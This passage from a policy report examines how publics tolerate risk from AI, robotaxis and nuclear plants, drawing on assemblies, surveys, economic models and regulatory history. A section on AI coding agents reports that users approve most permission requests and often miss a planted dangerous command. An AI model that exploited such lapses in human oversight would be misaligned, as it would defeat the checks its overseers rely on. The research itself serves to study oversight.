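An assembly takes days and involves few people. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a quicker exercise with 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Over two weeks in June 2023, participants used a website to complete a sentence about what they wanted to make sure of as companies make AI safe for the public, choosing between two possible endings at a time. They could also add their own endings for others to vote on. OpenAI agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond.

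The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote the other 44, including all of the top five. The top-ranked statement was that people should fully understand AI systems and avoid relying too heavily on something they don't understand. A call for sufficient regulation ranked second, and a proposal to scrap regulations and let AI "run wild" ranked last. Six participants later discussed their concerns with OpenAI. One compared relying on AI with relying on satellite navigation, which had stopped people from memorising routes.

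The exercise was good at finding concerns the organisers had not put into words, but a regulator can learn little from it about tolerable risk. Participants had no briefing, and most never discussed the statements with anyone. A broad statement such as "it is used to help (not hurt) people" can also easily beat a narrow one about a single danger, since it covers that danger and many others. This casts doubt on the Collective Intelligence Project's conclusion that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk.

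The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, such as a comment that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". This is sensible if the aim is to help a company decide which risks to test for. But it excludes the view that no risk from AI is tolerable, so the ranking can't show how many people hold it.

### Assemblies in America and Ireland

In 2026, 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. Topics included accuracy, bias, transparency and the environmental effects of data centres. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that the residents approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations "with strong consensus".

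Ireland has held several citizens' assemblies on other subjects, but a proposal for one on AI has made little progress. In December 2025 a parliamentary committee called for an assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology, one of its 85 recommendations, according to the national broadcaster, RTÉ. The committee repeated the call in June 2026. The committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, argued in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that earlier assemblies had created "real momentum for action".

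The committee cannot set up an assembly by itself, because the houses of parliament must pass resolutions to establish one, as the prime minister, Micheál Martin, explained in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025). In October 2026 Martin planned a cabinet committee on AI instead, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026). He also announced a forum on AI's effects at work. Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly on 3 November, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026).

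### Can 40 people stand for a population?

Even if everyone invited agreed to take part, a panel of 40 would be a small sample. When opinion is evenly divided, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.155

or about 15 percentage points either way, compared with less than 4 for a random sample of 734. A random panel of 40 also has a 45% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. This matters if that group bears most of the risk, as people who use wheelchairs might if a driverless taxi failed to recognise them. Quotas can guarantee such a group a seat, but only if the organisers think of it.

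That margin applies before members influence one another. If a fifth of the variation in answers lies between groups, as in the earlier driving workshops example, one panel of 40 provides about as much information after deliberating as four or five people who answer separately, and the margin of error would be about 46 points.

The British juries show how much two panels can differ. Manchester and Coventry had the same programme, witnesses and facilitators, and voted similarly on three of the four uses of AI. But on job applications, the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. If jurors had voted independently, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. This gap was the largest of four, so it could still be chance, but a persuasive juror or memorable exchange in one of the rooms could also explain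 it.

Supporters of assemblies can reply that they want to know what a varied group of people can agree on after hearing the evidence, not to estimate a percentage, and that a large majority is informative even in a small panel. If only 40% of the public would support a proposal after the same discussions, a random panel of 40 whose members voted independently would still pass it by simple majority about 7% of the time. Requiring 24 votes instead of 21 would cut this to under 1%. By this reasoning, the jurors' 33 votes out of 36 for the most accurate kidney system are good evidence of what an informed public would choose, while the 15 to 13 vote on rehabilitation is too close to show what it would choose. Running several panels in different places would give stronger evidence.

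### Who chooses the witnesses?

Most assembly members arrive knowing little about AI, so the witnesses have a lot of influence. In Switzerland, Salathé spoke on both learning days and covered Swiss AI projects in the first talk. The assembly later recommended lasting public funding for AI research, and its examples included EPFL and Apertus, a language model EPFL helped build. Members also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end.

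This does not prove that the talks produced the proposal. In the survey, 57% of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, so members may have favoured academic research from the start. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people can't easily judge whether a programme is balanced if they don't know what it left out. An organiser that could gain from the recommendations should let someone else choose the speakers.

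The British organisers took more care. They recruited advocates for both sides, and three outsiders with no stake in the result checked the materials for bias. But the witnesses differed between scenarios. Jurors heard about medicine from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, while they heard about the other uses from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would operate the systems rather than live with their decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the comparison. The patient may have made errors seem more serious in medicine. But a rejected job applicant might have made an even stronger case for explanations, which would have widened the gap between medical and other uses.

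Both juries heard the same witnesses, so their agreement can't show whether the witnesses decided the outcome. Organisers could give parallel panels different witnesses, assigned at random from a list that both supporters and critics of the technology had approved. If the panels still reached similar conclusions, a regulator could be more confident that the witnesses had not decided the outcome. The same design could test for the effects of moderators.

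### Hidden objections

A joint statement can also hide disagreement. If the British jurors had issued only a joint statement, they might have recommended "a balance between accuracy and explanation" for rehabilitation decisions. In the secret ballot, 15 wanted a full explanation, 13 a partial one and eight none, so any single rule would have gone against the first choice of most jurors.

Juries on health data run for the Connected Health Cities programme in northern England reached joint conclusions, but organisers also polled each juror at the start and end. This combines the individual polling that makes a deliberative poll useful with an assembly's freedom to write its own proposals. For a decision about risk, organisers should publish the votes for and against each recommendation, including those that failed, and let dissenters add their reasons. Snohomish County might learn as much about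 the limits of its residents' tolerance from the more than 15 proposals they did not approve as from the 35 that passed.

### Small probabilities

The British jurors compared error rates of 5%, 15% and 25%, which are easy to picture. Regulators often deal with much smaller risks, and the British driving workshops suggest that giving people the figures may not be enough. But those workshops were much shorter than a five-day jury, and assembly members can spend an afternoon on the numbers and question a statistician.

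For everyday risks, organisers could translate probabilities into expected deaths. In a country of 70 million people, HSE's boundary of one in a million per person per year would mean 70 deaths a year if everyone faced that risk, and its upper limit for the public would mean 7,000. Members could then discuss which safeguards or benefits would justify a figure between the two. To check members' understanding, organisers could give half the panel the probabilities and the other half the expected deaths, and see whether both halves chose similar limits in a secret ballot before discussing them together.

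A catastrophe that may never happen has no steady annual death toll for panel members to discuss. They would instead have to decide what they would give up to cut its probability from 1% to 0.1%, and whether even 0.1% was too high. None of these panels tried to answer either question.

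## What people's behaviour shows about the risks they accept

Research on revealed preferences infers the risks people accept from the risks they already run, rather than by asking them. Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), assumed that society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its deaths through "trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". If so, the death rate from an established technology measures what the public accepts in return for its benefits, and a regulator could hold a new technology to the same standard.

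Starr measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure. He estimated the benefit of voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, as roughly what the average participant spent on them, and the benefit of involuntary ones, such as living with an electricity supply, as their contribution to people's income. Starr concluded that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones with the same benefit. Accepted risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so a technology twice as useful could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted.

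The risk from a driverless taxi is voluntary for its passengers and involuntary for the cyclists around it. Under Starr's factor, the acceptable risk for the passengers would be a thousand times that for the cyclists. HSE's upper limits on risk for workers and the public differ by only a factor of ten.

In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen saw merit in Starr's approach but found that his formulas depended too much on how one handled the data. The graph has so few activities that moving one or two can change the slope greatly.

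The assumption that society has already struck a good balance is harder to fix. Many respondents in Fischhoff's and Liu's surveys rejected existing levels of risk. The economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue in *Risk Within Reason* that society neglects familiar dangers such as driving and diet and overreacts to memorable but improbable ones and to new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate. If they are right, a regulator who used the death rate from driving as the limit for robotaxis would set the limit too high, because that rate reflects society's neglect of the dangers of driving.

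An average can also hide who bears the risk. Starr applied the method to the Vietnam War and found that Americans as a whole faced a risk of death similar to their risk from disease. Americans of military age, many of whom had been drafted, faced about ten times their normal risk of dying.

### The price of a small risk

Wages provide more precise evidence, because employers often have to pay extra for dangerous work. If workers need 1,000 dollars more a year to bear an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the implied value of a statistical life is

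$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

Suppose 10,000 workers are each paid an extra $1,000 a year for work that raises their annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Together they would earn an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them would die each year. The $10 million figure is a rate of exchange between money and small changes in risk, not a sum for which any worker has agreed to die. Regulators use it to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

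Economists estimate the extra pay for dangerous work by comparing people with similar education and experience in jobs with different death rates. The result assumes that workers know those rates. Workers who accept an extra 1,000 dollars for an added risk of death they believe is 1 in 20,000 are demanding 20 million dollars per statistical life. If the added risk is really 1 in 10,000, the economist will report 10 million. People who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs, so their pay understates what others would demand. Someone with no other job offer might accept the danger for no extra pay.

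### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, used the value of a statistical life to ask how much existential risk from AI would be worth taking for economic growth. In Jones's simpler model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g*, but each year of using it carries a risk *δ* of killing everyone. A planner runs the AI for *T* years and then switches it off for good. If consumption starts at 1, it ends at e^(*gT*), and the chance of surviving to enjoy it is e^(−*δT*). The planner therefore chooses *T* to maximise

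e^(−*δT*) × *u*(e^(*gT*))

where *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing that people get from consumption *c*. One more year of AI adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) through growth and costs *δ* × *u*(*c*) through the risk. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / *δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, estimated from wages and measured in years of consumption. Ten million dollars spread over 40 remaining years of life is 250,000 dollars a year, about six times what an average American consumes. In Jones's main example, growth is 10% a year and the risk is 1%, so the right side is 10. A year of life is worth only six years of consumption at the start, so the planner switches the AI on. As people become richer, each year of life becomes worth more relative to extra consumption, and the planner stops when its value reaches ten.

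How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal:

| If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth | Years of AI | Final consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| An eighth as much | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the right side would be five, and even the planner in the top row would never switch the AI on. SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* describes the work as starting with back-of-the-envelope calculations. The work is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for finding the answer.

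Wages show how workers trade money for risk at today's incomes. We can't use them to determine which row is right, because the rows differ over how people would value money if they had much more of it, and nobody has observed a society with 55 times today's consumption.

Jones also finds that if AI doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the planner would accept a one-off extinction risk of roughly 25–30%. This holds even if extra money quickly lost its value, because extra years of life don't lose theirs as people get richer. Yet half of the Australians in the SARA survey refused even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for benefits that included longer lives. They may have objected to imposing the risk on people who had not agreed to it, or cared about future generations, whereas a wage premium reflects only what a worker wants for a risk to their own life.

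Other versions of the model lead to different recommendations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers both how much existential risk a planner would tolerate and how much they would pay to avoid it, and finds that reducing the risk is worth the investment even when the risk is low. Houlden's extension of Jones's model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, originally contained a coding error. With the corrected code, published in August 2025, pausing AI is best in some cases where it was not in the original results.

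Extrapolating from small risks to large ones is the weakest part of any such calculation. At 10 million dollars per statistical life, a worker would want 1,000 dollars to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, 100,000 dollars for a 1% risk and 5 million dollars for a 50% risk. Many people would refuse the 50% risk at any price, and few could afford to pay 100,000 dollars a year to avoid the 1% risk. If all 340 million Americans paid that amount, the total would be 34 trillion dollars, about as much as the US economy produces in a year. Jones avoids this linear scaling by specifying how wellbeing varies with consumption, but the table shows how much the results depend on that specification.

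Extinction also differs from a large number of workplace deaths. When one worker in 10,000 dies, the others still receive their extra pay, and their employer can improve the equipment. Extinction would leave nobody to receive extra pay or learn from the mistake, so Starr's process of trial and error could not correct it.

### What robotaxi riders do

Robotaxis let researchers observe choices about a new technology, though the risks are far smaller. Hubbard reports that Waymo's busiest month for driverless rides in California was September 2026, with 50% more rides than a year earlier. The company says it provides 500,000 trips a week nationally (Miami Herald, 2026).

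Many riders pay extra for a driverless Waymo. The price-comparison app Obi analysed nearly 95,000 rides in and around San Francisco in the winter of 2025–26. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) gives average San Francisco prices of $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, so Waymo cost 13% more than Uber and 27% more than Lyft. The gaps were 31% and 41% in Obi's first report, according to In Business Phoenix's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*. Tesla charged $8.17, but its cars still carried a human safety monitor and customers waited longer.

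Some people also use Waymo often enough to pay for a subscription. In June, Waymo launched a Premier membership that gives invited customers priority pickups and 10% back on rides (Waymo, 2026) for $29.99 a month (Popa, 2026). At the average San Francisco price, a member would need about 15 rides a month for the cash back alone to cover the fee. Without membership figures, we can't tell how many people use the service this much. A record number of rides could come from new customers or from existing customers riding more.

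Treating the higher price of a Waymo like a wage premium does not give a credible price for safety, because riders may also enjoy the privacy or novelty, and some would otherwise pay a tip. Assuming a five-mile trip, as before, taking a Waymo instead of a human-driven car avoids about 16 injury crashes per million trips. If riders paid the extra $2.22 over Uber purely for safety, they would be valuing each avoided crash at about $139,000. The same calculation for Lyft gives $264,000. But if an Uber rider would normally add a 15% tip, Uber costs $20.09, which is more than the Waymo.

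### Demand after things go wrong

Serious incidents test whether riders' acceptance lasts. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and two federal safety agencies investigated. In May the company recalled cars that had driven into flooded roads, then paused freeway rides because of problems in construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts six recalls in all. Hubbard's figures show what happened to ridership:

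| 2026 | Waymo rides per week in California |
|---|---|
| April, at the peak | 330,400 |
| June | 315,000 |
| July and August | 288,000 |
| September | 357,000 |

Rides grew more slowly in the first quarter but still reached a new peak three months after the car hit the child. The summer dip looks more like a reaction to bad news, but it coincided with the freeway pause, which slowed many journeys. Freeway rides resumed gradually from the end of July, and total rides reached a record in September. This suggests that losing freeway routes reduced rides more than fear did. A better test would look only at journeys that never needed a freeway. If those had also fallen in May and June, lost trust would be a more likely explanation.

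Support for autonomous vehicles in San Francisco also grew over the longer term. Polls by the local advocacy group GrowSF put net support at −7 points in September 2023 and +38 in July 2025 (*Autonomous Vehicle Support*, 2025). Between those polls, a car from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended Cruise's permits. A later San Francisco Chronicle poll also found largely positive views, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*.

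In early 2025, about six in ten US drivers told the American Automobile Association that they feared riding in a self-driving vehicle, and only 13% would trust one. Waymo could have record ridership even if nearly everyone in California feared its cars. If the average customer takes two rides a week, the state's 357,000 weekly rides represent fewer than 180,000 people, or less than half a per cent of its population.

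Riding in Waymo's cars is consistent with the stated demand for cars that are four to five times as safe as human drivers, because Waymo's published injury crash rate is about five and a half times lower than its human benchmark. To learn whether people stick to that standard, researchers would need to observe whether they ride in a less safe fleet.

### How closely people watch AI agents

For AI agents, the more useful evidence is how closely people supervise them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports from the company's logs that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more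 often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Part of this change may reflect who keeps using the product. Suppose a fifth of new users approve everything automatically, the rest approve everything by hand, and nobody changes. If the users who approve automatically are 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, the share of sessions with automatic approval will still double, from 20% among new users to 40% among those who reach 750 sessions.

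*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used public records to track how 400 programmers' behaviour changed as they repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The share of reviews that approved the code rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by humans did not rise over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, but Yu and colleagues think habit is the likelier explanation because reviewers who approved more also commented less.

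More recent logs suggest that people check an agent's plans much more carefully than its individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

Users could approve 97% of requests even if they were paying attention. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of all requests. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had an outside firm pay 1,053 testers to work on a coding task, and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

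The testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, but they had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Its automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the company used this result to justify making the check the default for most subscribers in place of manual approval. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to interpret an approval as acceptance of a risk, because most testers who approved the command had probably not noticed the danger.

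Some participants in the Industry-Wide Forum wanted users to approve an agent's actions. If users caught mistakes as rarely as these testers did, this would reduce the agent's error rate in the earlier example only from one payment in 100 to about one in 116.

Self-reports support the same conclusion, though they depend on memory and candour. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code itself, the figure was 61%. Only 21% often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for connections to the internet and outside tools.

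Wu and colleagues found that between 62% and 68% of developers were very or extremely concerned about each of five dangers, such as leaked secrets and unsafe commands. But developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of the others). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Regulators therefore shouldn't assume that people who say they are worried will supervise closely.

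Default settings also make behaviour harder to interpret. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans have started with the automated check instead of manual approval. Manual approvals would drop sharply in the logs after this change even if no user's risk tolerance had changed. Anthropic also estimated from its wider customer data that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. Someone who stops reading requests to edit easily restored files may still want to read a request to send money.

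### Why a choice may not reveal a tolerance

People can accept a risk knowingly only if they have some idea of its size, and riders learn very little about rare crashes from experience. At the crash rates given earlier, nearly all regular riders would have the same uneventful record after a year in either kind of car. Similarly, a programmer whose agent has never deleted anything important has learned very little about how likely it is to do so.

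Riders may also believe that a robotaxi reduces their risk. When GrowSF asked supporters of autonomous vehicles for their reasons, 30% said the vehicles were safer than human driving and 16% said they were safer than ride-hailing services. Someone who takes a robotaxi for this reason is trying to avoid risk, and might stop riding if the safety record worsened slightly.

Early users are also unusual. Obi's first report found that 70% of people who had tried Waymo preferred it to Uber or Lyft, but that group excludes anyone who was too frightened to try it. Choices are also weak evidence of risk tolerance when the alternatives are poor. A night-shift worker with no bus home may take whichever car arrives, and an employee may use an AI agent because the employer expects it.

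Nobody asked pedestrians, other drivers or pet owners whether they were willing to share the road with robotaxis. After a Waymo killed a well-known neighbourhood cat in San Francisco in 2025, a city supervisor wanted local voters to decide whether the cars could operate there, according to KQED's *San Francisco Supervisor Calls for Robotaxi Reform After Waymo Kills Neighborhood Cat*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* describes a hearing in March 2026 where firefighters worried about cars blocking roads in an emergency and many members of the public spoke against Waymo. People who attend such hearings are no more typical of the public than Waymo's passengers, but their objections are at least evidence from people missing from the ridership figures.

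Some of the harm to bystanders doesn't come from crashes. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. A passenger's choice to ride in a Waymo doesn't show whether those drivers think the benefits are worth the loss.

### Comparing what people say with what they do

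The cleanest way to measure hypothetical bias is to split people at random, ask one half what they would choose, and give the other half the real choice. Economists have often compared stated and real choices for ordinary goods. Murphy and colleagues (2005) reviewed 28 such studies and found that stated payments were typically about 1.35 times actual payments, though some studies found much larger gaps.

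Applying that ratio to answers about AI risk would be a mistake. People overstate what they would pay for a product in a survey because they don't have to spend the money. When the survey is about a dangerous machine, they may overstate their caution, because they lose nothing by saying no to the machine. They could also understate their caution if they imagine watching an agent more closely than they would in practice.

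Direct measurements for autonomous vehicles and AI advice seem to be scarce. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on AI agents, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Some participants decided on each action as the agent requested it, and others wrote rules in advance about what the agent could do. Those who decided case by case approved 40% of the requests that went beyond what the task needed. Among randomly assigned participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach than case-by-case decisions did, so people were more permissive when they planned ahead than when they faced a real request. However, only 16 people in that comparison wrote rules, and writing a good rule takes skill as well as caution.

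A robotaxi company could test whether people's stated willingness to ride matches their behaviour. It could ask 1,000 residents who had never used its cars whether they would take a ten-dollar ride the next day, and offer that ride to another 1,000 such residents. If 30% of the first group said yes but 45% of the second took the ride, the survey would have overstated people's reluctance. The company could also show its crash record to a random half of each group to learn whether seeing it changed what people said, what they did, or both.

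## How public views enter AI safety thresholds today

Officials who set a safety threshold can measure how much risk the public will accept, invite comments on a draft, or assume an answer. Most limits now in force began as assumptions, including the British limits that regulators and researchers most often treat as a model.

### The nuclear precedent

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of nuclear risk. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". Many experts thought that risk figures were too difficult for most people, or that discussing them would only provoke objections. HSE nevertheless wrote its response, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), for the general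 public. It published the document as a basis for discussion and revised it in 1992.

HSE based its limits on death rates rather than on a survey. It looked at the risks people already ran and reasoned from there:

| Annual risk of death | Where the limit applies | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Workers in any industry | About the most that large groups of workers ordinarily accept, such as miners at the coalface |
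| 1 in 10,000 | Members of the public near any large industrial plant | Ten times stricter than the limit for workers |
| 1 in 100,000 | Members of the public near a new nuclear power station | An inquiry recommended it, and new stations could meet it |
| 1 in 1 million | Boundary of the broadly acceptable | About the risk of electrocution at home, which does not change how people behave |

The limit for workers is based on revealed preference and has the usual weaknesses of such evidence. There is even less evidence for how the public limit was derived from it. HSE thought the public limit should clearly be at least ten times stricter, and added that the result happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

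Deaths on British roads have since fallen from more than 5,000 a year to about 1,600, so the limit is now roughly four times the average road risk. HSE kept the same figure in 2001, and its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that hold dangerous chemicals, takes its limits from the 2001 document.

People might have chosen a different limit if asked. When Liu and colleagues asked South Koreans about ordinary cars three decades later, half would accept no more than one death per 100,000 people a year, which is ten times stricter than HSE's limit for the public. The comparison is rough because the survey was in another country and its question was closer to acceptable risk than to tolerable risk.

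The British public could comment once the figures existed, and 24 organisations and individuals had done so by July 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. A second public inquiry, into a new station at Hinkley Point, had more effect. Michael Barnes, the barrister who led it, proposed that nobody nearby should face a risk above 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE adopted this as its benchmark for new nuclear stations, making it ten times stricter than the 1 in 10,000 limit it kept for large plants in general. The inquiry gave objectors a public hearing, but Barnes, rather than the people who would live near the station, chose the number.

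Public inquiries still influence nuclear regulation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) derived several of its numerical targets from arguments made at inquiries and from government policy statements. The targets guide its inspectors but are not legal limits.

When HSE extended its framework to other industries, it received more than 150 responses to the draft, most of them favourable. Consultation has also helped decide whether people should face a risk at all. HSE reports that responses to draft regulations on lead confirmed that the public was still concerned about young workers, and the final version bans under-18s from jobs such as lead smelting. Evidence that people objected to exposing teenagers to lead was enough for that decision, without an estimate of a tolerable death rate.

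### Floods, aircraft and reactors

HSE also set a limit for accidents that could kill many people at once, based on earlier official decisions. The designers of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding, had to keep the chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. At Canvey Island, a group of industrial sites on the Thames, safety improvements had cut the calculated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE inferred that society would tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a major disaster that was hard to avoid, and would want the chance to be below 1 in 5,000 if possible.

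HSE later turned the Canvey figure into a criterion for single industrial sites. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is estimated at more than 1 in 5,000 a year. Ministers had judged the Canvey risk just tolerable after Parliament discussed it, so elected politicians had at least considered the question. The Thames Barrier figure is much weaker evidence of public tolerance because it comes from an engineering specification that few Londoners can have known about.

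Aviation regulators worked from accident records. US guidance on airliner design requires that any system failure capable of causing a catastrophe should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Earlier airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible failures of this kind. The limit for each one is therefore

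(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

For someone who flies 20 hours a year, the 100 failures together would add a risk of about two in a million per year, close to HSE's lower boundary. The calculation assumes that the past accident rate is acceptable and does not use passengers' opinions.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also based its safety goals on existing risks. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people nearby already face, with a similar limit for cancer. In principle, a population with more accidents would get a looser limit, even if its members were no more willing to live near a reactor.

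Cost can change a limit too. HSE advises against building most new housing near a hazardous chemical plant if residents would face a risk of death above 10 in a million a year. This limit is ten times stricter than its general limit for the public because refusing planning permission costs little compared with making an existing neighbourhood safer. The rules therefore protect residents of old and new houses differently, even though both groups may be equally cautious.

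### The "careful and competent" driver

The British government studied public opinion on self-driving vehicles, but the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 had already set the minimum safety standard at the level of careful and competent human drivers. When the Department for Transport asked for evidence in the summer of 2025, the open questions were whether to set a higher standard and how to describe it.

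Some respondents thought that "careful and competent" was too low a standard for machines and might make the public less willing to accept them. Others expected that a higher standard would delay vehicles that could prevent crashes. Industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a higher standard in measurable terms.

*Automated vehicles* also cites research by DG Cities, which found that a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support, although safety was not a priority for many respondents. DG Cities was one of three organisations that ran the government's public workshops, according to BIBA. The government nevertheless proposed the minimum the act allows. It argued that a higher standard had no agreed definition, would delay the benefits of the vehicles, and would go beyond a draft United Nations regulation. That regulation also uses the phrase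 "careful and competent" and should take effect in early 2027. These are serious practical reasons, but none concerns how much risk the public would tolerate.

The international phrase may allow a stricter standard than this argument suggests. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a test for automated lane-keeping systems that defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. In the British workshops, one participant proposed the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. Britain could therefore meet some of the demand for a stricter standard by making its tests harder, without changing the wording.

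The public had more influence on how the draft principles describe good driving than on the level of safety they require. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) presents the workshops as a way to inform the principles. The department published this research and the draft principles on the same day, 17 June 2026, so outsiders could not discuss the findings before the government responded to them.

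Anyone could comment on the draft, and the government said no technical expertise was needed. It asked people whether they agreed with the standard, why, and what they would prefer instead. Those questions can reveal objections, but the government didn't ask what crash rate people would tolerate, and respondents to a consultation are self-selected. In late 2026 the statement is still a draft, and the government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027, according to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

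### Companies that set their own limits

For general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots and agents, developers mostly decide what risk is acceptable. The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies whose models pose systemic risks, meaning harms that could spread across society. A company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice and sending the EU's AI Office a framework that explains how it manages these risks.

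The Code, which dates from July 2025, requires signatories to describe and justify how they will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. They must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do. Estimates of the probability and severity of harm are optional. The Code lists surveys and community consultations among the ways to gather information about a model's effects on people, but it does not require signatories to find out what level of risk those people would accept.

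California's law SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise little. A developer that wrote down a strict risk tolerance could be fined for exceeding it, while one that kept its wording vague would be harder to catch.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. One criterion was whether a company seeks outside guidance or public input when it sets its risk tolerance. Nearly all the companies scored 0% on it. The highest score, 10%, was for using published research and information from industry forums, not for consulting the public.

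The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion. Companies can therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, but they have almost no practices on public input to copy.

The evaluation covers only companies' written frameworks, so it can miss other efforts to consult the public. Meta, for example, has held deliberative polls on chatbots and agents, and OpenAI agreed to consider the results of the Collective Intelligence Project's exercise on AI risks. Neither effort produced a tolerated level of catastrophic risk, and no company's framework documents a process for setting one. Some frameworks have also changed since the researchers read them, including Anthropic's, which was reissued in February 2026.

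Without such a process, companies can set very different thresholds. xAI's framework addresses misuse that causes more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would meet xAI's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's. Members of the public might favour either threshold or a different one, but neither company has published evidence that it consulted them.

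The versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that SaferAI's researchers assessed also contained clauses on marginal risk. Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without them, since its own model would add little risk. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Under such a clause, a company can tolerate more risk because of a competitor's decision, even if the public has become no more tolerant.

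### What experts would base a threshold on

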